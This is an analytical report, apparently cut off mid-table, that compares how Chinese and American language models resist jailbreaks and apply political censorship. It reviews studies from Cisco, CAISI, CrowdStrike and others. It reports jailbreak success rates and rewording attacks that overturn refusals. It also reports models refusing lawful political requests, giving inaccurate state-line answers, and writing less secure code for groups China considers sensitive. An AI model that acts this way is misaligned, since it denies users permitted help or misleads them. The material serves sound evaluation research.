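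This kind of test comes closer than Cisco's or Enkrypt AI's to measuring practical help, because it leaves out what anyone could look up. But Amodei did not give the model version, the number of questions or other models' scores, or say whether Anthropic had used a jailbreak. The absence of blocks shows that the model was willing to answer, but not whether its answers were correct. He added that he did not think the models available then were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. Most press coverage focused on the first half of that statement, but the second half is just as important for judging the risk in 2025.

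Amodei also had interests at stake. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, he used the same interview to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and he mentioned that Anthropic had released a new defence against jailbreaks that day. His claim may still be true, but it needs outside confirmation. CAISI's 2025 release on DeepSeek does not confirm it because the release gives no separate result for biological weapons.

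### Large differences between Chinese models

By November 2025, Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells tools for governing AI systems, had put about 300 prompts to each of several Chinese and American models. Its report, *What We Learned from Red Teaming the Latest Open Source Generative AI*, lists the Chinese models as DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and MiniMax's M2. Kerravala's *The Chinese AI Surge* (2025) repeats that list, but the DeepSeek scores are for a later model, V3.2-Exp.

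| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (Alibaba) | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 87% | 32% |

A model's country of origin was a poor predictor of its score. MiniMax M2 scored as well as Claude and slightly better than GPT-4.5, while two Alibaba models differed by 52 points. Kimi K2 gave safe responses 81% of the time but resisted fewer than half of the jailbreaks.

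These scores probably overstate how well most of the models resist jailbreaks. The 300 prompts included neutral ones, which raise the safe-response rate without testing a model's safeguards, and Holistic AI does not say how many were jailbreaks. Its attacks also seem to have been mild. V3.2-Exp resisted 87% of them, but weeks earlier, according to press figures, the DeepSeek models CAISI tested, including V3.1, had complied at least 95% of the time under a public jailbreak. DeepSeek probably did not strengthen its safeguards sharply between the two versions, since a public jailbreak made for V3.2 worked throughout FAR.AI's 2026 tests of the newer V4 Pro for *Security Stress Test*. If Holistic AI's attacks were weak, MiniMax M2's 100% score shows only that it could withstand weak attacks.

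Some evidence supports MiniMax M2's good standing relative to other models. In July 2026 the security company F5 gave it about 80 on an index of resistance to common attacks, compared with 93 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. F5 also found wide variation among Chinese open-weight models. On this evidence, MiniMax M2 was fairly hard to attack for an open model, but no longer level with the best American model.

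### Testers who sell protection

All three firms sell AI security or governance products. In its post, Cisco recommends third-party guardrails and mentions its AI Defense product. Enkrypt AI advises customers to adopt guardrails, monitoring and continuous testing, which its platform provides. Holistic AI concludes that businesses can use Chinese models safely with its governance software, so it had a reason to report weaknesses but also a reason not to scare customers away from the models altogether.

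A commercial motive is more likely to affect the choice of comparison and the wording of a headline than the raw count of answers. Cisco's 100% for R1 is also hard to dismiss as marketing, given DeepSeek's own similar result. The motive matters more in the contrast with American models. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same week by the non-profit FAR.AI, found that R1's guardrails were easy to remove, but so were those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers can train further. Futurism quotes the head of Adversa AI, another security firm, as saying that every model can be broken with enough effort.

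Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, may have compromised R1's safety, though ITPro notes that there was no direct evidence for this. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared R1 with V3, a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. One kind of attack succeeded about 47 percentage points more often against R1 than against V3. Requests for malware succeeded about 25 points less often against R1, although more than 60% of them still worked. Reasoning training seems to have created some weaknesses and reduced others, so it cannot by itself explain why Cisco's attack always worked.

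### What has changed since January 2025

The comparison models in Cisco's January 2025 test are now old. In a later Cisco test of 15 closed models, single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both below 3%. Attacks on the same two models succeeded more often in longer conversations, 11% and 25% of the time. The two tests used different requests and attacks, so the figures do not measure progress exactly, but GPT-4o's 86% is no longer a useful guide to how an American model will respond.

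HarmBench has also become less useful for comparing models. The cloud company Ubicloud reported in 2026 that three of the four models it tested refused 96 to 99% of the benchmark's prompts. The benchmark can't rank models when nearly all of them score that high. Its prompts have been public for more than two years, so developers have had time to train on them.

CAISI's 94% result for R1-0528 confirmed the early tests' central finding that R1 was easy to jailbreak. In Cisco's tests, however, GPT-4o and Llama had failed nearly as often as R1, so the clear gap between countries in CAISI's results is largely due to the newer American models it used for comparison. CAISI did not confirm Enkrypt AI's multiples or its chemical and biological findings, and it did not check whether the instructions Colville's group obtained would work.

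## How consistent the political refusals are

DeepSeek's R1, which was easily jailbroken on hazardous requests, was also inconsistent in its political refusals. In early 2025 it refused about 85% of one set of political prompts and less than 2% of another. A model with robust political refusals would keep to official positions regardless of the wording, language or product, even after another company had adapted its weights. Chinese models come close to that on a few subjects, above all Taiwan. On most others, their behaviour depends on the developer, how the user asks and the language used.

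### Two very different counts for R1

The higher figure comes from Promptfoo, a Silicon Valley company that makes tools for testing AI systems. Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* reports that the company sent R1 1,360 prompts in English, about 20 on each sensitive subject, from Taiwanese independence to the Cultural Revolution. For 1,156 of them, about 85%, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out before answering and gave a canned statement, often in the tone of a nationalist press release. Promptfoo counted each of these as a refusal. The Washington Times (2025) mistakenly gave 1,156 as the number of questions asked.

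Many of the prompts were provocative. One asked for ways around media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, which is more a request for help than a question. Webster adds that most of the prompts R1 answered were not specific enough to China. A student asking about Chinese history would probably be refused less than 85% of the time.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested DeepSeek's hosted R1 model through the company's API in February and March 2025. They asked it in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, an outlet that archives material censored in China.

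| R1's response | Topics | Share of 646 |
|---|---|---|
| Error message from the API | 4 | 0.6% |
| Empty reply | 8 | 1.2% |
| Reasoning mentioned the topic, but the answer contained none of its key words | 72 | 11.1% |
| Answer contained at least one of the topic's key words | 562 | 87.0% |

Promptfoo treated missing reasoning as the sign of a refusal. By that measure, at most 12 of these 646 topics would count as refusals, because R1's reasoning mentioned the topic in every other case. The two teams got different results even though they tested the same model within about two months of each other. Language probably doesn't explain the difference, since Qiu and colleagues tested R1 in Chinese, and other testers have usually found tighter control in Chinese. Promptfoo reached R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host models, so a host's settings may explain some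 of the difference.

The questions probably account for most of the variation. Qiu and colleagues asked R1 to comment on a "social issue in China", a mild opening, and many of their topics concerned public health, the economy or culture. R1 suppressed nothing on the environment or technology, although the authorities had censored at least one article on each. It suppressed the most on legal institutions, politics and history.

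The 13% of topics that Qiu and colleagues recorded as suppressed is a minimum for how often R1 followed the government's line on their questions. An answer passed if it contained a single word from the topic, even if it went on to praise the government's handling of the matter. The China Media Project's count of complete answers, described earlier, points to much heavier control.

### What the service does and what the weights do

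DeepSeek's service must have produced the four error messages, since a model's weights generate only text. The eight empty replies probably came from the service too, though a technical fault could have caused them.

The 72 answers that dropped the topic are harder to classify. Qiu and colleagues suspected covert filtering between R1's reasoning and its answer. To test this, they gave the reasoning to DeepSeek's V3 and compared V3's answer with R1's. Words such as "objective" and "transparency" often appeared only in V3's version, while R1 more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. These differences may not be evidence of filtering, because V3 is a different model with its own style and "innovation" is an ordinary word.

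They also ran 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics and found no suppression. With only 20 topics, this could be chance. If R1 lost track of 11% of all topics, sensitive or not, a set of 20 would contain no such case about one time in ten. A finer comparison, of how many of a topic's words appeared in the answer, better supports their view that R1 treated sensitive topics differently (p = 0.001 for specific events and 0.029 for broader themes).

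The pattern could arise without a hidden filter. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested R1's weights with no filter around them. R1 refused 45% of requests for computer code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Before refusing, R1 often drafted a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, but its reply said only that it could not help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", which suggests a separate device, but ordinary refusal training could have the same effect. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) also found political censorship in locally run R1 weights.

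The filter on DeepSeek's website behaves differently. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, reports in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that it asked DeepSeek's chatbot to list Chinese Nobel laureates. The chatbot named several scientists, but when it began to write "Liu", for the dissident Liu Xiaobo, the whole reply vanished. A model cannot withdraw words it has already sent, so the service must have deleted them.

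### Chinese and American models on the same questions

Tests of R1 alone cannot show whether other companies' models would refuse the same questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

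| Model | Refused when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models (Llama 2 and GPT versions) | 0–2.8% |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain it. But among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused six times as often as ChatGLM. The ChatGLM version was the only Chinese one from before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, which suggests that the rules increased refusals. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference, and that their study's design cannot establish cause.

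The averages also don't show how predictable each model was. A rate of 36% would reflect a consistent political line only if DeepSeek's model refused the same third of the questions every time. It could also have refused every question about a third of the time.

DeepSeek's adherence included inaccurate answers as well as refusals. Pan and Xu judged about 22% of its responses completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models they scored. They cannot have counted refusals as inaccuracies, because BaiChuan refused 60% of the time but had an inaccuracy rate of only 8%. DeepSeek's model therefore either refused or gave a completely inaccurate answer in 50 to 58% of cases, depending on whether the 22% is a share of all replies or only of those it did not refuse. Some of those errors will have come from ignorance. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist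 known for nuclear weapons technology, which could be a deliberate evasion or a guess by a model whose training data hardly mentioned him.

Political refusals can also extend to harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

The study is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is now, because Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and seven of the nine models date from that year.

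Reporters Without Borders tested newer chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found that their answers differed in form. DeepSeek's V3 refused most often and most directly, while Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers, some of them false. When asked about China's place in the organisation's press freedom index, DeepSeek apologised that it could not answer, Qwen gave the previous year's ranking and said that the government protects free expression, and Ernie called the organisation a Western political instrument. All three replies adhered to the official position, but a count of refusals would include only DeepSeek's. Reporters Without Borders campaigns against Chinese censorship and gives no rates, so its examples are better evidence of how the chatbots adhere to the official position than of how often they do.

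### What CAISI's score counts

CAISI's CCP alignment score is meant to capture answers like Ernie's. It is an average over questions, each with its own list of party talking points, so models can reach the same score in different ways. With four questions and four talking points each, a model that agrees with all four points on one question and none on the others scores 25%, and so does a model that agrees with one point on every question. A score of 26% therefore doesn't mean that 26% of the answers were propaganda.

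Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and it agreed with very few talking points in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI rated it as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528 in Chinese, but less censored in English.

These figures can't be compared with those in CAISI's September 2025 report, such as the fourfold gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones, because CAISI tested Kimi with more questions and a longer list of narratives. Kimi's 26% therefore doesn't show that it is twice as compliant as V3.1, which scored 12% in Chinese on the September test, according to Ticong. R1-0528 is a fair comparison for Kimi because CAISI ran both models on the newer test.

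CAISI's results for Kimi contradict a claim, published in the American law and policy journal Just Security, that CAISI finds alignment with the party deepening in every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. Moonshot released Kimi more than five months after R1-0528 came out, yet Kimi scored about the same in Chinese and lower in English. CAISI's main assessments of 2026 don't establish a trend either. CAISI gave no alignment score for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI, 2026) or for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. Its joint report with the British AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only cyber abilities.

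### Why testers disagree about language

Kimi's score was nearly four times as high in Chinese as in English, but Reporters Without Borders got almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese from the three chatbots it tested. Pan and Xu's results fall in between. The models they tested refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

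The testers disagree partly because they counted different things. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models shifted from refusing towards deflecting when users wrote in Chinese. A model that refuses a question in English and recites the official position in Chinese follows the official line in both languages. A count of refusals would make it look stricter in English, while CAISI's score would make it look stricter in Chinese. Kimi could in principle have refused some questions in Spanish and Arabic despite its low scores in those languages, although CAISI describes it as relatively uncensored in both.

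The choice of questions also affects whether a chatbot's answers differ between languages. Reporters Without Borders concentrated on the most sensitive subjects, such as Liu Xiaobo, the camps in Xinjiang and the legitimacy of one-party rule. If a chatbot always gives the official line on these subjects in Mandarin, the languages can differ only if it is more open in English, and apparently it was not. The organisation also tested chatbots on their companies' own services, where a filter may catch a dissident's name in any language.

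Chinese developers are not responsible for all of the language gap. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports two audits in which commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, probably describes the same research and names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among these models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to satisfy Chinese censors. Their models presumably picked up the tendency from Chinese text, much of which comes from state media or has passed through censorship. A Chinese model's score in Chinese therefore reflects both the developer's political training and the text the model learned from, and a tester can only separate the two by asking an American model the same questions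 in Chinese.

### Questions about other countries

Political training can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026 the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, a think tank in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries, on topics from cuisine to human rights. According to its report, *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), Kimi K2.5 answered a question about Australia's view of the international order with one sentence on Australia, then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

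Anthropic's Claude graded each answer from 0 to 3. A grade of 2 or more meant that material about China had displaced much of the answer. In English, 551 of 5,760 answers (just under 10%) scored 2 or more, and about two thirds of those barely mentioned the country the question was about. Answers about food, geography and most economic subjects were normal. CEIAS then repeated the questions in Mandarin.

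| Model | Answers diverted to China, ten most affected topics, English | Same topics, Mandarin | Answers about Taiwan that followed the official line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 14% | 14% | 97.5% |
| Average | 24% | 59% | 81% |

The ten topics are those where the models did worst, so the averages exaggerate how often an ordinary user would see this behaviour. One of the worst topics was each country's policy on Taiwan, which is really a question about China. Qwen diverted 86% of its English answers to that question. If it was among the ten, Qwen's average on the other nine was only about 6%, and its political training hardly spread to questions about other countries. Kimi's training spread much further. It diverted 69% of its answers about how other countries treat their political opposition,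 compared with 19% for DeepSeek.

The models were far more uniform on Taiwan itself. Qwen began an account of Taiwanese food by stating that the island is an inalienable part of China. Even so, GLM-5 gave an acceptable answer half the time.

CEIAS concludes that sensitive topics trigger the official language whichever country the user names, and its results support that. It also suggests that particular keywords are the trigger, but it didn't test this by changing the words within a topic. It asked each question once per language, translated the Mandarin version automatically, and relied on Claude's grades without a full human check. It ran the models through OpenRouter, whose hosts may add their own instructions. CEIAS acknowledges that the same models might behave differently when a user runs them locally.

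### Insecure code for sensitive clients

CrowdStrike looked for a subtler effect on the quality of R1's code. It gave R1 50 coding tasks and varied one sentence of background, such as who the code was for or where the client was based. With no such background, R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time. When the sentence mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%" in its text and "up to 50%" in its summary. Readers could easily take this to mean that half the code was insecure.

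CrowdStrike ran each task five times, so the Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, of which 68 had serious flaws. At the baseline rate, about 48 would have. If the baseline also comes from 250 independent answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time in a single comparison. But CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of background details, enough for a few such gaps to appear by chance, and it does not mention correcting for this. Stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all made the code less secure, because chance gaps would be unlikely to fall on the groups that Beijing considers sensitive.

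The grading adds some uncertainty, because the language model that judged the code agreed with a human checker on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. CrowdStrike also publishes no figures for how American models' code changed when the same groups were mentioned, so its post does not establish that the effect is specific to R1. In one variation, R1 wrote code for the Islamic State, but CrowdStrike does not publish the result. It would have shown whether R1 responds to a terrorist group the same way as to a religious minority.

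CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write bad code. It suggests, without having tested the idea, that political training may have led R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. If so, political training made R1 less secure as a side effect, without anyone diverting money or staff from security.

### Whether the behaviour survives in new models

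Many companies do not use a Chinese model as it comes, and may instead train another model, called the student, on its answers. This process is known as distillation. In July 2026 Semafor reported that CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, had distilled a student from DeepSeek's V4 Flash and found that the political censorship did not carry over. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, V4 Flash claimed there was no evidence for them, while the student said the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one that left China out, and had models from four American companies judge the answers.

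This was a fairly easy test for the student model. CTGT's founder, writing as cgorlla, explains in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that the student started as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and learned finance tasks from V4 Flash. Its political behaviour was therefore American to begin with, and training on financial reasoning was unlikely to change that. The result is reassuring for a bank that wants to distil a Chinese model for similar work, but it is weak evidence about models built from DeepSeek's weights, where the political training is already present. CTGT sells distilled models, though it says that those it ships to customers don't use Chinese ones.

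Earlier distilled models gave mixed results. DeepSeek trained versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. Fortune (2025) ran a small version on a laptop and found that, unlike R1 on DeepSeek's website, it would discuss Tiananmen and the repression of the Uyghurs. It would not answer whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad. CrowdStrike found that a larger version built on Llama often showed even stronger biases than R1 in its coding tests. Since Llama is American, those biases probably came from R1's answers. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from R1 across many subjects, while CTGT's learned about finance, which may be why only some of the distilled models picked up R1's political behaviour.

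Researchers have also removed or weakened political refusals in the open weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports drawing more truthful answers on censored subjects from several Chinese models, including R1-0528. CTGT did not test whether its student model had inherited V4 Flash's general safety refusals, so its experiment cannot show whether political refusals are easier to lose than hazard refusals.

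## Studies that compare political and hazardous requests in the same models

A tester can find out whether Chinese models refuse political requests more firmly than hazardous ones only by measuring both refusal rates in the same models, under the same conditions, with requests of similar severity. Few testers have tried this. Pan and Xu asked only about politics, and CAISI used a jailbreak for its hazardous requests but apparently not for its political questions. Liu and colleagues made the fullest attempt so far in September 2026, testing ten models. When they asked plainly, the four main Chinese models refused every hazardous request and a somewhat smaller share of the political ones.

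### Requests of similar severity

Studies need to compare political and hazardous requests of matching severity, because any model should refuse the more dangerous of two requests. If a model won't explain how to make a nerve agent but gives a frank opinion on Chinese tax policy, the contrast shows little about its developer's priorities.

Liu and colleagues chose political requests that are harmful in themselves. They started with 96 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging an election, staging a military coup or persecuting an ethnic minority. They took the non-political requests from AdvBench, a public test set from 2023 that includes requests about hacking, harassment, illegal goods, copyright, and chemical or biological harm. They rated both sets on the same harmfulness scale and kept 58 requests from each. The two groups match in average harmfulness, but the individual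 requests are not paired.

This choice limits what the comparison can show about censorship. American companies also want their models to refuse to help with ethnic persecution, so such a refusal is not evidence that a model follows official Chinese positions. Liu and colleagues' second experiment, on lawful petitions and protests, tests something closer to censorship, but it includes no hazardous requests to compare with the political ones.

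### The difference-in-differences estimate

Liu and colleagues compared the two countries' models with a difference-in-differences estimate, a standard tool in the social sciences:

estimate = (Chinese political rate − Chinese hazardous rate) − (US political rate − US hazardous rate)

Each rate is the share of requests refused. Subtracting the hazardous-request rate from the political rate removes the effect of general caution. If Chinese models refused everything ten points more often than American ones, both Chinese rates would be ten points higher, and the increase would cancel out. A positive estimate means that Chinese models refuse political requests more, relative to hazardous ones, than American models do.

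A positive estimate doesn't show that Chinese models are weak on hazards. The refusal rates in this table are invented.

| Invented case | Chinese, political | Chinese, hazardous | US, political | US, hazardous | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% | (90 − 90) − (60 − 90) = +30 |
| Case B | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% | (90 − 60) − (90 − 90) = +30 |

In case A, both groups refuse hazardous requests equally often, and the estimate is positive only because the American models help with more political requests. In case B, the Chinese models refuse hazardous requests less often than the American models. Both cases give the same estimate, so assessing hazard safeguards requires the four rates behind it.

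### An estimate that depends on two American models

| Model | Political requests refused | Hazardous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 87.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 20.7% | 84.2% |
| **American average** | **64.7%** | **94.3%** |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 96.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100% |
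| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 87.9% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.4% | 100% |
| **Chinese average** | **88.8%** | **100%** |

With these rates, the estimate is (88.8 − 100) − (64.7 − 94.3), or +18.4 percentage points, which is close to case A. All eight models refused hazardous requests more often than political ones, and the Chinese models refused more of both kinds than the American models.

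Most of the estimate comes from Gemini and GPT-4o. It falls to 16.8 points without GPT-4o, and the rates in the table imply that it would fall to about 7 without Gemini. Without both, it is −0.9. The two remaining American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude, refused 88.8% of the political requests on average, the same as the Chinese models. Counting Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, as Chinese reduces the estimate to 13.1 points.

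Chance could also explain the result. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese", and about a quarter of them produce an estimate at least as large as the true labels do (p = 0.243). Liu and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a distinctively political pattern at this level is limited.

The hazardous column is more relevant to the claim that Chinese developers neglect serious hazards. None of the four Chinese models answered any hazardous requests, while the American models answered about 6%. These Chinese developers have clearly trained their models, or set their filters, to refuse openly harmful requests. However, developers may now know AdvBench, like HarmBench, too well for it to distinguish one strict model from another. Its requests were also made without a jailbreak, so the result is compatible with R1-0528's poor resistance to CAISI's jailbreak.

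CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights without a filter, whereas Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals. Some of the perfect scores may therefore come from the provider's filter rather than the model. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), DeepSeek's filter blocked a few purely financial questions, mostly because the accompanying documents named Chinese political leaders. Kimi K2.6 refused nothing when the researchers accessed it through an intermediary, but they warn that Moonshot's own service might have filtered the same questions. Such refusals were rare, with 18 in 23,736 attempts across eight Chinese models.

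The political rates are uncertain too. Liu and colleagues adapted their political requests from a set by Andrew Hall, who writes the newsletter Free Systems. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall reports testing five models in March 2026. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all of his direct requests, while DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80% of them. In Liu and colleagues' test, however, DeepSeek refused 79% of the requests. Liu and colleagues may have tested a newer version. They also used only some of Hall's requests and judged the answers differently from Hall, who scored resistance on a five-point scale. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on either figure to measure how DeepSeek's models treat authoritarian requests.

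Anthropic now trains and evaluates its models on Hall's requests, according to *Free Systems trains Claude directly* (2026), a post on his newsletter. In later comparisons that use these requests, a high score for a newer Claude model could partly reflect that training.

### Changing only the country

For their second experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen who wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests covered 18 topics, from the minimum wage to rules on online speech. The researchers varied the country, whether the citizen wanted to organise other people, and whether the aim was to support or oppose the government. The requests came in sets of three, one for each country, that differed only in the names of two cities and the government.

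| Requests refused, in English | About China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused the same request about 62 percentage points more often when it concerned China. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined for Chinese cities and referred the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise identical, so neither their severity nor a general tendency to refuse can explain the gap. Mentioning a place can't explain it either, because the models treated foreign and fictional places much alike.

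Language models sorted the replies into refusals and answers, which could have introduced errors. Human coders checked a sample of 480 replies and found a similar gap, with refusals making up 77% of replies to requests about China and 22% of replies to requests about foreign countries. All four Chinese models showed this gap. It was largest for DeepSeek, at 79 percentage points, and smallest for Doubao, at 38, partly because Doubao also refused 61% of the requests about foreign countries.

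American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing nearly a quarter of the requests about China and none about foreign democracies. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) suggests that this caution extends to other countries with restrictive governments. The study comes from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and covers ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments that restrict speech, compared with 14% for permissive governments.

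One possible reason is the risk to the user, because organising a protest is more dangerous in China than in Canada. When the models tested by the Oversight Board advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited legal and personal risk, although the Board cautions that a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable. Whatever makes American models more cautious with requests about China could also explain part of the Chinese models' 62-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the American gap is only 23 points.

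When the requests were in Chinese, the gap between the Chinese models' outright refusal rates for requests about China and about foreign countries fell to about 18 percentage points. But about 22% of the political replies in Chinese were hedged or gave only part of the help requested, compared with 2% in English. When Liu and colleagues also counted those replies as failures to help, the gap in Chinese rose to 32 points.

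### Opinions and mobilisation

The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people organise collective action. To test whether Chinese models make the same distinction, Liu and colleagues compared requests to organise others, for example in a petition or strike, with requests to write something alone, such as an opinion piece.

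| Requests refused by the four Chinese models, in English | Express an opinion | Organise other people |
|---|---|---|
| In support of the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Against the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help with organising raised refusals by 27 points on average, and opposing the government raised them by 15. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise peaceful support for the government, a higher rate than for requests to write criticism of it. A aim of suppressing opposition would not by itself explain why developers would block rallies in the government's favour.

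This result is less certain than the effect of naming China. Refusals also rose by 8 points when the citizen wanted to organise something apolitical, such as a charity book drive, so some of the 27 points may have nothing to do with politics. Liu and colleagues estimate the extra effect in political requests at 19 points, but it was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for having only four Chinese models (p = 0.26).

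The four models also differed greatly. When the citizen wanted to organise rather than express an opinion, refusals rose by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but fell slightly for DeepSeek, the model that reacted most strongly to the mention of China. The average therefore doesn't describe a rule that all Chinese developers follow.

The models also refused 42% of requests to write criticism of a government, even though these involved no organising. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi could apparently distinguish criticism from organising, since they correctly labelled 95% of such criticism as not mobilising anyone when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Doubao refused even to classify most requests about organising people in China, though it did classify the apolitical ones.

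Liu and colleagues offer three explanations for why the refusals extend so widely. Developers may overblock because a forbidden answer could get them into trouble with regulators, while an unnecessary refusal carries little risk. Training models to refuse other harmful requests may also have led them to refuse anything that looks sensitive, or the models may have learned the habit from state media in their training text. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because Chinese and American developers differ in their training data and methods as well as in the rules they follow. Changing only the country in a request shows that the model reacts to the mention of China, but not that Chinese regulation caused the reaction.

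### Political refusals under rewording

A high refusal rate was a poor predictor of whether a model would keep refusing when a request was reworded. When Liu and colleagues reworded political requests that a model had refused, without changing their substance, the Chinese models complied with 74.5% of them in English, compared with an average of 40.7% for the American models.

| Model | Refusals overturned, English | Refusals overturned, Chinese |
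|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 68% | 39% |
| Doubao | 69% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 91% |
| DeepSeek | 88% | 58% |

Claude and Gemini account for the American advantage. OpenAI's two models fell in the same range as the Chinese ones, and on Chinese-language prompts the gap between the two countries' averages narrowed to 14 points. GPT-5.5 had refused nearly 90% of the political requests in the earlier comparison, slightly more than Claude, but rewording overturned its refusals almost eight times as often as Claude's. Gemini had refused only 21% in that comparison, but its refusals were among the hardest to overturn. Liu and colleagues used 144 prompts for this test, a different set from the 58 matched requests, so the comparison between strictness and robustness is approximate.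 They describe the results as preliminary.

Rewording overturned far more of the Chinese models' political refusals than would be expected if those refusals were unusually robust. But most of these prompts asked for help with authoritarian projects, and a model that complies with those might still keep to the official line on Taiwan. Liu and colleagues also give no results for reworded hazardous requests, so their study doesn't show whether the same models would have complied more or less often with requests about weapons or cybercrime.

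### Removing the politics from a prompt

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate refusals based on safety from censorship, which they define as an explicit refusal caused by political sensitivity. They removed the political intent from political prompts and checked whether the models still refused.

Half of their 3,600 prompts came from tweets that the platform had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half came from Promptfoo's set of questions sensitive in China, which the company had used to test R1 and which Yadav and colleagues rewrote to fit six countries. For the second version of each prompt, GPT-4o extracted the topics, and the researchers asked the model only whether it could answer questions about them. They treated a refusal at that stage as censorship because the request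 contained almost nothing harmful.

| Model | Original prompts refused | Topic-only prompts refused | Fall in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
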